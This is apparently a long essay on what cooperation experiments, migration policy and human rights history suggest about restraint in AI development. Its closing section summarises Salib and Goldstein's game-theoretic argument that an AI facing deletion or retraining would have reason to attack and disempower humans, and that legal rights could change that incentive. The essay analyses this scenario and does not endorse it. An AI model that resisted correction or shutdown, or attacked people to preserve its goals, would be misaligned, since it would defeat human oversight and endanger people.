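In the public goods game, each missing token makes the group slightly poorer. Some dangers instead do little harm until people cross a threshold, and then people lose nearly everything. Milinski and colleagues (2008) studied a danger of this kind in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put students in 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a joint account. If the group's payments reached €120, or €20 each on average, everyone kept the rest of their money. If the payments fell short, students in some groups would probably lose the rest, and students in other groups might.

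Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90%, one of ten when it was 50%, and none when it was 10%. A student who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20. In a group that paid nothing, each student would keep an average of €4 at 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Failure at 10% risk was therefore sensible, at least financially. But at 90% risk, half the groups failed even though success would have left every member much better off.

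Unlike the students in the previous experiment, the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) could communicate. Their success then depended almost entirely on whether they knew the threshold, the number of chips their group had to contribute to avoid a loss. The 400 students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to ten cheap chips, costing €0.10 each, and ten expensive ones, costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few, each member lost about €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

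When students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups reached it. Ten of the 20 groups knew only that they would lose between €10 and €20 if they failed, and all ten succeeded. In another 20 groups, students knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, with every number equally likely. All 20 failed. Sixteen contributed so little that failure was certain, and the other four had at most a one-in-five chance of success.

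The payoffs explain the difference. With a known threshold of 150, a student who expects 135 chips from the others can prevent a €15 loss by contributing 15 chips, which cost €6. Students who trust the others to contribute their share therefore gain by contributing too. With an unknown threshold, each chip above 100 reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each member. The chip also pays each member €0.05. Uncertainty therefore turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, because a student who contributes an expensive chip gives up €1 and gets back only €0.20, although the chip is worth €2 to the group.

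Uncertainty about the threshold also changed how students used their promises. When they knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged. When they did not, they proposed an average group total of about 166 chips and pledged about 158, but groups contributed fewer than 80. Barrett and Dannenberg compare this with climate diplomacy, in which countries agreed to limit warming to 2°C and then pledged too little to meet that goal.

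Nobody knows at which level of capability AI becomes dangerous, or whether there is one such level. If developers behave like these students, this uncertainty could undermine an agreement more than disagreement about how bad a disaster would be. Every developer could want to avoid disaster and still think its own next model is unlikely to cause one. Research that located the danger more precisely could therefore make restraint easier to agree on and better aimed. A limit chosen only by negotiation would help less, because developers could go slightly past it without expecting a disaster.

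*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites experimental evidence that people cooperate more when they know a dangerous threshold exists, even if they do not know where it is, than when there is none. But restraint could be harder with AI than in these games, because a single reckless developer might cross the threshold however cautious the others were, whereas ten students could make up for one another's shortfalls. Barrett and Dannenberg's students also knew they would suffer a loss if they fell short, even when they did not know its size. A developer who thinks disaster unlikely is more like the students in Milinski's lowest-risk condition, who never reached their target.

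### People who cannot reply

Future generations cannot reward anyone for restraint or punish anyone for greed. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) put people recruited online in the United States into groups of five, each representing a generation. Each group had a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group if the members took 50 or fewer in total; otherwise, later groups got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

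When each person decided alone how much to take from a shared pool, 68% took no more than their fair share, ten units. Yet of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation, only four were still full, and none lasted to the fourth generation. In most groups, a minority had taken far too much. In 20 other pools, each person voted on how much everyone should take, and every member received the median (middle) amount voted for. All 20 pools lasted until the game ended.

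Much of this follows from arithmetic. If 68% of people take a fair share and groups of five form at random, everyone will take a fair share in only about 15% of groups. A majority will do so in about 81% of groups, which is enough under the voting rule. Voting also changed people's choices, with 88% voting for a fair share or less. Hauser and colleagues suggest that some people had taken too much in the first version because they feared their restraint would be wasted.

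Voting worked well only when the result bound all five members. When three members followed the median of their own votes and the other two took what they liked, far fewer pools survived. In computer simulations based on the players' real decisions, a pool had an 84% chance of lasting 15 generations under the full vote and a 1.5% chance under the partial one. A safety agreement among three of the five leading AI developers could likewise fail because it would not bind the other two.

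This experiment is some evidence that voters will support institutions that protect future people, which Persson and Savulescu doubt. Most players voted to leave half the pool, even though nobody in the current generation gained from leaving anything behind. But they gave up little, because the most anyone could win was a $1 bonus. The researchers also imposed the voting rule, so the players never had to agree to adopt one.

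### Foreigners

People also have to cooperate with outsiders who are alive now. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) measured parochialism, which means cooperating more with members of one's own group, among 18,411 people. Each person made 12 decisions, each with a different partner. In every decision, they had ten units of money and could give any number to the partner, who would receive double. The partner could do the same for them. Partners came from the same country, another country, or a country that the researchers did not reveal.

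People gave about 41% of their money on average. They gave compatriots more than other partners in all 42 countries. The difference was small, at about 0.3 units out of ten, but statistically significant in 39 countries. People favoured compatriots just as often when they chose in private as when they expected the researchers to publish their choices. They also expected compatriots to be more generous, which partly accounted for the favouritism.

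Buchanan and Powell claim that hostility to outsiders develops mainly in harsh conditions, which Persson and Savulescu reject. In these results, parochialism was no weaker in countries with effective governments or a strong rule of law, and no stronger where infectious disease had been common. This favours Persson and Savulescu, but Romano and colleagues found a preference for compatriots rather than ill will towards foreigners, and their game gave players no way to hurt foreigners. Generosity towards compatriots and foreigners alike did vary between countries, and was higher where disease had been rarer. Safe surroundings may therefore make people kinder to everyone without removing their preference for compatriots.

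*Universalism: Global Evidence* found more variation with a different question. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden asked 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide imaginary sums of money between a member of one of their own groups and someone outside it. People count as more universalist the more equally they split the money, and the study found large differences both within and between countries. The two studies don't contradict each other, because sharing one's own money with a foreigner is a different choice from dividing money between a foreigner and a compatriot. Romano and colleagues think such differences in design may explain why some earlier studies also found more variation than theirs.

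Contact with the wider world may weaken parochialism. Buchan and colleagues (2009), in *Globalization and Human Cooperation*, let people in six countries keep money, give it to a local group or give it to a group that included people from other countries. Those who lived in more globalised countries, or had more international connections, gave more to the international group. *Social identity mediates the positive effect of globalization on individual cooperation* attributes part of this effect to people's sense of belonging to the world as a whole. *Wealth-relative effects in cooperation games* notes that globalised countries are also richer, which could also explain the effect. If wealth is the cause, cooperation might last only as long as people share in that wealth.

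*Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* reports that people who identify with humanity as a whole also cooperate more within their town and country, so caring about the world does not seem to come at the expense of neighbours. In *Local Reasons to Give Globally*, Buchan, Jeong and Ward (2017) found in South Korea and the United States that a strong local identity can also extend to the whole world.

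For inclusion and sharing, the size of the bias matters as much as how common it is. Bostrom and colleagues' proposal that a state made rich by AI should give away a small part of its income could work if people mildly preferred their compatriots, but not if they were completely indifferent to foreigners. These experiments show little sign of such indifference, although they involved only modest or hypothetical sums of money and nobody had to give up any power.

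### What people expect of each other

Since many people cooperate only if they think others will, mistaken beliefs about others can prevent cooperation that most people want. Andre and colleagues (2024) found such a mistake in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. 69% of respondents said they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, but on average, respondents guessed that only 43% of people in their country would. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, which covered 63 countries, also found high support, averaging 72% for a range of climate policies.

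A gap of 26 percentage points between the true figure and the one people believe could decide whether they cooperate. In the previous section's stag hunt, each player needed to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would cooperate. Someone with the same threshold who met a random compatriot would cooperate if they knew the true figure was 69%, but would refuse if they thought it was 43%. Correcting the belief would change their choice without making them more generous.

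People can tell an interviewer they would pay without paying anything, though, and some of the 69% would surely change their minds when asked for the money. The public's guess may be less mistaken than it looks if people were predicting what their compatriots would do rather than what they would say. Still, games with real money show that expectations matter. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment trusted one another more when they knew the threshold, because each could see that the others had good reason to keep their word.

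Talking can also help people keep going after a bad start. In the game described in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages about players' feelings and expectations improved results even in culturally mixed groups. They worked by encouraging people already inclined to cooperate, and had no effect on determined free riders. AI companies that would like to slow down might gain from telling one another so, but a company set on winning would probably ignore them.

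### From students to states

Hauser and colleagues call their game a great simplification of real life, and the other games are too. Most players were individual strangers with little to lose. Companies and governments, however, answer to investors and voters, and the prize in AI could be worth more than any experiment could offer.

Some of these worries have partial answers. Romano and colleagues used imaginary money in most countries, but in Brazil, India and Poland they paid a random half of the players and found no significant difference in generosity or parochialism between paid and unpaid players. Hauser and colleagues cite studies in which people playing online for small sums were about as generous as people in laboratories playing for ten times as much. The results also don't depend entirely on students. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* reports experiments with 1,762 adults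 in 15 very different populations. Some people in every population were willing to pay to punish unfairness, though their willingness varied greatly, and in several populations people also punished excessive generosity.

The experiments help show what causes cooperation, because researchers changed one condition at a time and compared the results. Students who gave three tokens out of 20 under one rule gave 18 under another. Groups nearly always avoided a catastrophe when they knew the threshold, but never did when it was uncertain. If rules, information and beliefs can make that much difference, a poor record under one set of conditions is weak evidence about behaviour under another. None of the experiments or surveys shows how OpenAI or the Chinese government would behave. Companies and governments might respond less strongly than students, but they too decide partly by what they expect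 their rivals to do.

A harder problem is that the experimenter enforced the rules in the punishment and voting experiments, so those results apply better to companies under one government than to rival governments. Barrett and Dannenberg's 18 successful groups relied only on pledges that nobody enforced. Rival governments could do the same, but the students had the advantage of knowing exactly where the danger began.

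## What does the record on migration show?

Migration tests people's willingness to include outsiders more severely than experiments can, because a country that admits foreigners gives them a place in its economy and often, in time, a vote. Economists estimate that freer migration could bring enormous gains, but most would go to the migrants, who cannot vote in the elections that decide whether they may come. When refugees seek entry, each government can also hope that another country will take them in.

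### Trillion-dollar bills

A worker who moves from a poor country to a rich one can often earn several times as much for the same work. *Economics and Emigration* (Clemens, 2011) collected estimates of what the world would gain if everyone could move freely. Many were between 50% and 150% of world output, while removing all remaining barriers to trade or investment would add a few per cent at most.

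Clemens checked the estimates with rough arithmetic. Suppose one billion people in rich countries earn $30,000 a year and six billion in poor countries earn $5,000. A migrant might gain only 60% of the $25,000 difference, or $15,000, if migrants are less productive than the workers they join. The gain would also shrink as more people moved, so suppose it averages $7,500. If half the people in poor countries moved, those three billion migrants would gain about $23 trillion a year, or 38% of world output. Clemens thought a total gain of 20–60% was plausible after allowing for the effects on everyone else.

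The result depends heavily on whether workers in poor countries earn little because of who they are or where they live. Clemens cites a study of Tongans who applied to move to New Zealand, which chose among them by lottery. The winners' gains were only somewhat smaller than the wage gap between the two countries, so most of the gap came from location. The result also depends on how far wages fall where migrants arrive. White South Africans' wages did not drop much after apartheid ended, although the people newly free to compete with them outnumbered them six to one.

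Borjas (2015), in *Immigration and Globalization*, argued that the large gains predicted from open borders are probably illusory. In his simple model, wages in the rich North are four times those in the poor South, and anyone can move at no cost. World output rises by $40 trillion a year, or almost 60%, but only if 5.6 billion people move, about 95% of the South's population. Wages fall by 39% in the North and rise by 143% in the South, while capital owners' income rises by 57%.

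Borjas then asked what would happen if migrants brought with them some of the habits and institutions that had kept their own countries poor. In the next table, a spillover of 0% leaves the North as productive as before, and one of 100% makes it only as productive as the South. The last column gives the change in the income of the North's original inhabitants after paying the migrants' wages.

| Spillover | Change in world output | Change in Northerners' income |
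|---|---|---|
| 0% | +$40.1 trillion | +$12.7 trillion |
| 25% | +$24.2 trillion | +$5.3 trillion |
| 50% | +$8.8 trillion | −$2.3 trillion |
| 75% | −$5.5 trillion | −$10.2 trillion |

Nobody knows the size of the spillover, as Borjas acknowledges, but he sees a hint in how governments behave. If the gains were real, he argues, some country would surely have opened its borders to collect them. But his own figures suggest another reason borders stay closed. Even with no spillover, less than a third of the gain goes to Northerners, and Northern workers lose while owners of capital win. A government that answers to those workers could have good reason not to open its borders, however large the total gain.

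The model is also of little use for judging smaller changes, because Borjas assumes that the whole spillover happens as soon as the first migrant arrives. Clemens's more modest claim is harder to dismiss. On a cautious reading of the estimates, he says, letting less than 5% of the people in poor regions emigrate would bring larger gains than abolishing every remaining barrier to trade in goods and flows of capital. Kennan (2013), in *Open Borders*, also found that the gains, after subtracting the cost of moving, were about as large as those from an economic miracle that more than doubled incomes in less-developed countries.

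### Who takes in refugees?

The argument about wages concerns people who move to earn more. Refugees flee persecution or war, and nearly all governments say that somebody should protect them. Suhrke (1998), in *Burden-sharing during refugee emergencies*, asked why governments had shared the costs of defence and environmental protection with some success, but had achieved much less for refugees. Her work led other scholars to treat refugee protection as a public good. When one country shelters refugees, even countries that didn't help benefit from the greater stability and from knowing that the refugees are safe.

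As with other public goods, each government therefore has a reason to let others bear the cost. Governments can also make matters worse for their neighbours by tightening asylum rules, which may divert people to the next border.

Geography also makes any bargain over refugees unequal. In *Protection by Persuasion* (2009), the political scientist Alexander Betts argued that countries next to a war have little choice about hosting refugees, while rich countries far away can do nothing and still get most of what they want. The neighbours therefore have little to bargain with unless they link refugees to something else rich countries care about, such as security or trade.

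The latest figures fit this account. In *Mid-Year Trends* (2026), the United Nations refugee agency (UNHCR) reported 41.7 million refugees in the world at the end of June 2026. Another 8.6 million people were waiting for a decision on asylum, and conflict or violence had displaced 69.4 million within their own countries. Sixty-five percent of refugees lived in a country next to their own. Low- and middle-income countries hosted about seven in ten, although Germany was among the six largest hosts.

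The differences are even greater relative to population. UNHCR's *Mid-Year Trends* (2025) reports that Lebanon had one refugee for every eight inhabitants in mid-2025 and Chad one for every fifteen. Other countries can relieve such hosts by resettling some of their refugees, but they resettle few. According to UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026), 81,800 refugees arrived through resettlement or private sponsorship in 2025, about one for every 500 refugees worldwide.

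Counting refugees may understate what some countries contribute. Thielemann and Dewan (2007) point out in *Why states don't defect* that a country can also help by sending peacekeepers to prevent people from having to flee. But peacekeeping doesn't provide housing for people who have already fled, such as refugees in Chad.

### Europe tries to share

The European Union should be well placed to share responsibility for refugees. Its members are mostly rich, have a common court, and have made binding law together for decades. In 2015, when more than a million people arrived to seek asylum, EU governments agreed to relocate 160,000 of them from Greece and Italy to other member countries.

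EU member states relocated 34,705 people, out of a target of 160,000. According to the European Court of Auditors (2019), governments never allocated 7,744 of the places and set aside another 54,000 for resettling Syrians from Turkey. That left a legal commitment to relocate 98,256 people, and member states met about a third of it. Hungary and Poland took nobody, and Czechia took 12 people. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that all three had broken the law, more than two years after the scheme ended.

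Unwillingness was part of the trouble, but the auditors mainly blamed how few people registered. Some 480,000 might have qualified, but Greece and Italy registered fewer than 42,000. Many refugees were already on their way to countries they preferred, and officials lacked the staff to reach them or failed to convince them that the scheme was worth waiting for. The scheme worked fairly well for those who did register, relocating 80% of them from Greece and 89% from Italy. But many did not stay where governments had sent them, including 86% of those who went to Lithuania.

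A voluntary scheme did no better. More than a dozen countries together pledged about 8,000 places, but EUobserver's *EU asylum relocation scheme struggles to deliver* reported about a year after the launch that only 884 people had moved.

The EU's new migration pact, which began to apply on 12 June 2026, is meant to make sharing responsibility for asylum seekers compulsory without forcing any government to accept people. Each country owes a "fair share" of an annual solidarity pool. It can take in asylum seekers, provide help such as staff or equipment, or pay for each person it does not take. European Newsroom reported the price as €20,000 per person. This resembles the advice economists often give about public goods, since a country that finds hosting refugees very costly can pay one that finds it less costly.

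The pool for 2026 was 21,000 relocations or €420 million. In a statement to the Council of the EU, Spain objected that the law set a minimum of 30,000 relocations or €600 million. The other governments justified the smaller pool partly by the pact's late start in the year. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2642* (2025) shows that countries pledged even less than the smaller pool required. Hungary and Slovakia pledged nothing. Austria, Croatia, Czechia and Poland received full exemptions because they already faced heavy migration. Cyprus, Greece, Italy and Spain were entitled to receive help and did not have to give any. At €20,000 a person, the pledges were worth about 12,700 relocations, or 60% of the pool.

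Much of that need not involve moving anyone. Germany, which made the largest pledge, and other countries could count asylum seekers who had already travelled on to them, if the countries they were helping agreed. In November 2026, Euronews reported that just 1,283 asylum seekers would be relocated that year, the pact's first (*EU to relocate just 1,283 asylum seekers in 2026*, 2026). On 3 December, ministers agreed on the pool for 2027, which Euronews' *EU reduces migration solidarity to 11,000 relocations* (2026) described as a further cut.

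The pact still improves on 2015 in one respect. Most governments have accepted a duty to contribute something under the new rules, whereas the earlier quotas provoked open defiance. But governments seem to have accepted this duty because the new rules require less of them. This is close to Barrett's result that treaties have the most members where they add the least.

### Agreements that worked

The most successful agreement about refugees is the Refugee Convention of 1951. It forbids countries from returning refugees to places where they face persecution, and almost 150 countries have joined it or the 1967 protocol that extended it. The governments that negotiated it made it easier to accept by limiting it at first to people who had fled because of events before 1951, and countries could limit it further to events in Europe. The convention left out the hardest question, which is how to share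 the burden of asylum. Its preamble says this burden may be unduly heavy for some countries, but no article obliges the others to take on part of it.

Governments did share responsibility for refugees after the wars in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. By 1979, neighbouring countries were pushing refugees' boats back out to sea. At a conference in Geneva that year, other governments offered about 260,000 resettlement places, and the neighbours agreed to let people land. Each side could see whether the other was keeping its promises, and the United States wanted the plan to succeed because it had fought in the region. Those conditions are unusual, and few governments feel a comparable stake in refugees from Sudan.

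The Global Compact for Migration (2018) is a broader but weaker commitment. It sets out 23 objectives, such as saving migrants' lives, fighting traffickers and making legal migration easier, but it binds no country to them and affirms each country's right to set its own migration policy. Even so, the United States left the negotiations in 2017, and Hungary, Austria, Australia and several others withdrew before it was adopted. The UN General Assembly endorsed the compact by 152 votes to 5, with 12 abstentions. The United States, Hungary, Poland, Czechia and Israel voted against it. Governments review progress every four years, starting in 2022, but a country that has done nothing faces no penalty.

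Free movement in the EU shows that governments can cooperate much more on migration when their own citizens benefit. Through the 1980s, as Clemens recalls, soldiers on the border between East and West Germany might have shot a Pole who tried to cross to the West. Poles can now take a job anywhere in Germany. The EU achieved this by making the right to work in other member states mutual and tying it to a common market that members valued, with a court to settle disputes. It also gave nervous governments time by letting existing members restrict workers from Poland and seven other formerly communist states for up to seven years after those states joined in 2004. Germany used the whole period.

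The Nordic countries opened their labour markets to one another in 1954, and West African and South American countries have made similar agreements but carried them out less fully. Free movement usually links countries whose citizens expect to use it in both directions. A poor, distant country can offer little in return for access to Germany's labour market. Free movement can also lose public support, as it did in Britain, where immigration was among the main reasons people gave for voting to leave the EU in 2016.

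### Whom will people accept?

In March 2022, eight days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, EU governments agreed to give Ukrainians temporary protection, with the right to live, work and go to school in the EU. More than four million people have used it. Poland, which had accepted nobody under the 2015 relocation scheme, took in about a million. Czechia took in hundreds of thousands, which is why it is exempt from contributing to the solidarity pool for 2026 (Radio Prague International, *EU states agree on solidarity fund for 2026, Czechia exempt from contributions*).

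Several things made this possible. The law had been ready since 2001, so ministers only had to activate it. Ukrainians could already enter the EU without a visa and choose where to go, which spared governments a quarrel over quotas. Many of Ukraine's neighbours also feared Russia. Sympathy clearly mattered too, but people did not extend it equally to everyone.

A survey experiment from before the invasion helps explain the difference. *How economic, humanitarian, and religious concerns shape European attitudes toward asylum seekers* (Bansak, Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2016) asked 18,000 people in 15 European countries to compare imaginary applicants. The researchers randomly varied each applicant's age, job, religion and reason for fleeing to measure the effect of each separately. People preferred applicants who could easily find work, whose stories were consistent, and who had suffered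 badly, for instance through torture. They were also about 11 percentage points less likely to accept a Muslim than an otherwise identical Christian.

So these Europeans cared about need, but also about what the newcomer could contribute and whether he or she resembled them. Parochialism seems stronger here than in the games with foreign partners, where people gave compatriots only slightly more money. One reason may be that accepting a new neighbour feels like a bigger commitment than giving away a small sum.

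The same three researchers found more agreement about fairness between countries. In *Europeans support a proportional allocation of asylum seekers* (2017), large majorities preferred to divide asylum seekers according to each country's capacity instead of leaving them where they first arrived. Support fell when people learned that this would bring more asylum seekers to their own country, but a majority still favoured it. Europe's governments may therefore have been less willing than their voters to share responsibility. But answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to act, and a person who wants asylum seekers divided fairly can also want far fewer of them to come.

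### Is a closed border a failure to cooperate?

Many people would say that a country can turn migrants away without failing to cooperate. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that communities could not keep their distinctive character without some control over who joined them. David Miller, in *Strangers in Our Midst* (2016), likewise defends the right of citizens to decide their country's future, which immigration can permanently change. On this view, a border is part of how citizens cooperate with one another, since they pay for each other's schools and pensions and reasonably want a say in who joins them. Both philosophers accept that refugees have a stronger claim to admission than people looking for better wages.

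The economist Paul Collier worried in *Exodus* (2013) that very rapid migration would weaken the mutual regard that makes people willing to help strangers in their own country. Borjas shares many of Collier's doubts about open borders but complains that he supports this claim with anecdotes. *Ethnic Diversity and Social Trust* (Dinesen, Schaeffer and Sønderskov, 2020) provides better evidence. It reviewed 87 studies and found that people in more diverse places trust one another slightly less on average. These studies cover only the levels of migration that governments have allowed, so they can't show what would happen if billions of people moved.

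The philosopher Joseph Carens gave the best-known reply in *Aliens and Citizens* (1987), comparing citizenship of a rich country to a feudal privilege. People inherit it at birth, it greatly improves their prospects, and it is hard to justify to those born without it. Clemens argues that if a taste for living among similar people justifies keeping foreigners out of a country, it might also justify keeping fellow citizens out of a neighbourhood. A defender of borders can answer that citizens have agreed with one another, but not with foreigners, to live under the same laws and taxes.

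This dispute weakens part of the pessimists' case. Someone who thinks countries may choose their members will not see a refused work visa as evidence that humanity cooperates badly, and the large estimates of lost income don't settle whether countries may do so. The record on refugees is much harder to excuse, whatever one thinks of open borders, because governments fell short of their own commitments. They accepted a duty to protect refugees in 1951, and in 2015 EU members bound themselves to relocate 98,256 people.

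### AI as immigrant and as substitute

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Harari compared AI systems to immigrants. He said that people who worry about immigration usually fear that newcomers will take jobs, change the culture or prove politically disloyal, and that AI systems will do all three. He added that they will arrive at the speed of light and need no visas. The comparison helps us think about how much change a society can absorb and who should consent to it. But it is misleading about responsibility, because immigrants decide to come and have their own interests at stake, while companies decide where to offer AI systems and collect the revenue.

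AI might also change how many people want to move. The writer Calum Chace told the Mixed Migration Centre (2019) that it would probably reduce migration by making well-governed poor countries richer, so that fewer people felt desperate to leave. He added that if machines eventually did most paid work, people would have no reason to move for a job, since there would be no jobs in either place and everyone would be rich. He also expected face recognition and better predictions of migrants' routes to make borders easier to control.

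Chace's forecast assumes that the wealth from AI reaches poor countries. If it stayed mainly in the countries that own the technology, those countries might need fewer foreign workers just as more foreigners wanted to come. Migrants could then lose the job prospects that made Europeans in Bansak and colleagues' experiment more willing to accept them.

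## What does the record on rights show, and could rights extend to AI systems?

On migration, governments have mostly refused to make large sacrifices for outsiders. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the major exception. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, Kaufmann and Pape call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history and use it to investigate why such efforts are so rare.

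### Sixty years against the slave trade

When Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, Britain had more to lose than any other country. British ships had carried 52% of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. Other countries did not follow Britain's example as it had hoped. Slave ships changed flags, and from 1811 to 1850 they still carried about 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade. Britain bribed and threatened other governments, kept naval squadrons off Africa and the Americas, and fought a short war with Brazil in 1850. The campaign ended only in 1867, when Cuba began to enforce its ban on importing enslaved people.

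Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease, in its campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, and that the campaign cost it 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income between 1975 and 1996 in aid that recipients could spend where they liked. But little of the British figure was public spending. Britain spent 0.05% of national income on the navy, courts and diplomats, and 0.09% on compensation to slave owners. Most of the rest was business that Britain gave up, so the total depends on an estimate of how its trade would otherwise have grown.

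Kaufmann and Pape argue that Britain paid more for domestic reasons than out of sympathy for Africans. The movement's core was made up of Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England. They wanted to root out corruption in English society and saw the slave trade as part of it. At several decisive moments, a mainstream political faction needed the activists' support and took up their cause to get it. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll", after the political practice of trading votes.

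Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols, which found that principled opposition to slavery was the main factor behind support for keeping them. This finding is compatible with Kaufmann and Pape's account, since conviction can explain who wanted the campaign while coalition politics explains how they secured it. The campaign seems to show both moral progress and political bargaining. The progress was limited, since Parliament compensated the slave owners when it freed their slaves in the 1830s but paid the freed people nothing.

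This history is evidence against extreme pessimism about human nature, because a country made large sacrifices for strangers over two generations. But if Kaufmann and Pape are right, people will seldom make such sacrifices for foreigners' sake alone. In that case, a campaign to protect foreigners from the effects of AI might do best as part of a domestic cause, such as limiting the power of technology companies.

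### Do human rights treaties change anything?

The fight against the slave trade also led to one of the first international treaty regimes, which its members were prepared to enforce with warships (*In the Cause of Humanity*, 2021). Modern human rights treaties have much weaker enforcement. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway, 2002) points out that they also lack the mutual pressure that supports trade agreements. A country that breaks a trade agreement hurts its partners, who can retaliate, but other states have little reason to punish a government for torturing its own citizens, because this does them no direct harm.

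Hathaway collected data covering 166 countries and nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified a given human rights treaty generally had better records than countries that had not, but the advantage disappeared once she controlled for other influences such as war, economic development and democracy. No treaty was reliably associated with better practices, and several seemed to be associated with worse ones. Hathaway wrote elsewhere that the average practices of members and non-members of the convention against torture were nearly impossible to tell apart.

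Hathaway's explanation is that governments get credit for joining a treaty, while hardly anyone checks what they do afterwards. Joining can also reduce the pressure for real change. Among full democracies, she found better practices in those that had ratified. She did not conclude that treaties cause abuse. Governments with bad records may be keener to join, and outsiders may learn more about abuses in countries that have joined.

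The political scientist Beth Simmons addressed the first of these problems in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). To separate a treaty's effect from a government's reasons for joining, she used factors that influence ratification but should not directly affect abuse, such as how difficult a country's legal system makes ratification. She also studied cases of people using treaties within their own countries. Simmons found that treaties can help by putting reforms on the political agenda, giving people grounds to sue and encouraging protest movements. They helped most in countries between dictatorship and stable democracy, where people had both a reason to demand their rights and some freedom to do so. *Justice Lost* notes, however, that the hopeful findings concern democratic or democratising states, while reform is most needed under the most repressive governments.

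Christopher Fariss took up Hathaway's other problem in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014). Most ratings of torture and political imprisonment come from annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. The people who write these reports now look harder and count more kinds of mistreatment as abuse, so a country that improves can keep the same score. Fariss compared the ratings with records of mass killings, which researchers update as new evidence appears. He assumed that the standard behind those records had stayed constant, but allowed the standard behind the annual reports to change. His corrected scores improve from about 1980, and in later work he found that better scores correlate with treaty membership. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replied in 2018 that the improvement depends heavily on the records of mass killings, which could become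 less common even if torture did not.

Political rights have recently declined on most measures. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates democracies, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, and 72% of the world's people lived in the autocracies. The American organisation Freedom House recorded its nineteenth consecutive year of declining freedom in 2024. Particular groups can lose rights much faster. Afghan girls could attend secondary school until the Taliban returned to power in 2021 and barred them. Over a longer period, the gains are still enormous. In 1900, New Zealand was the only self-governing country that let women vote in national elections, and now almost every country that holds elections does.

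If nobody monitored an AI agreement, governments would be tempted to sign it without complying, as Hathaway describes. But reckless AI development in one country could endanger others, so their governments would have a reason to enforce limits on it. They lack that reason when another government tortures its own people. Agreements on how a government treats its own people in an economy run by AI would be more like human rights treaties, and would probably depend on the same courts and movements.

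### Who belongs in the moral circle?

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that it grows partly through reasoning. Once people have to justify their conduct with reasons that others can accept, they find it hard to say why those reasons should apply only within their own group. The abolition of slavery and votes for women both fit this account.

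The expansion of rights also fits a less flattering explanation. People who gained rights could often help to win them. Enslaved people revolted, women marched and workers went on strike, while governments and employers had their own reasons to give way. Rights may have expanded partly because excluded groups gained bargaining power, and they might not extend to beings that have none.

Farmed animals are the clearest test of whether people grant rights out of kindness, since animals cannot organise or bargain for them. Farms now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that humanity's record of granting costly rights out of kindness is spotty at best, and that shoppers refuse to pay even slightly more to prevent great suffering.

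Voters have sometimes been more generous. In a 2018 ballot measure, about 63% of California voters chose to ban the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces, although this was likely to raise prices. As in Hauser and colleagues' game about future generations, people may support a rule that binds everyone even if they would not make the sacrifice alone. But a slightly larger cage is a small concession, and the number of farmed animals has kept growing. Moral progress among humans is therefore weak evidence about how people would treat a new kind of being that could not defend itself.

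### Why might people give rights to AI systems?

Salib and Goldstein propose rights for AI systems that could defend themselves, for reasons that don't depend on kindness. They assume a system that has roughly human ability, can anticipate what people will do, and has goals that partly conflict with people's. They also assume it would have some chance of winning a conflict with humanity but could not be sure of winning without heavy losses.

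Under present law, such a system would be its owner's property. The owner could delete it or retrain it to have different goals, and would have good reason to, since a better-aligned replacement would be worth more. The system could expect to lose everything it was trying to achieve, so it would have a reason to disempower people before they stopped it. People who understood this would have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, listing the AI's first.

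| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between developers racing each other. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off.

A right not to be deleted could give an AI reason to obey people rather than fight them, but only if exploiting it yields enough for both sides. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, people still exploit the AI, but the law restrains them enough that the AI gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would bring it 1,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI would still need more than 1,000 to obey, and people would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, so 3,999 would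 not be enough to satisfy both. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, because everything it gives the AI comes from them.

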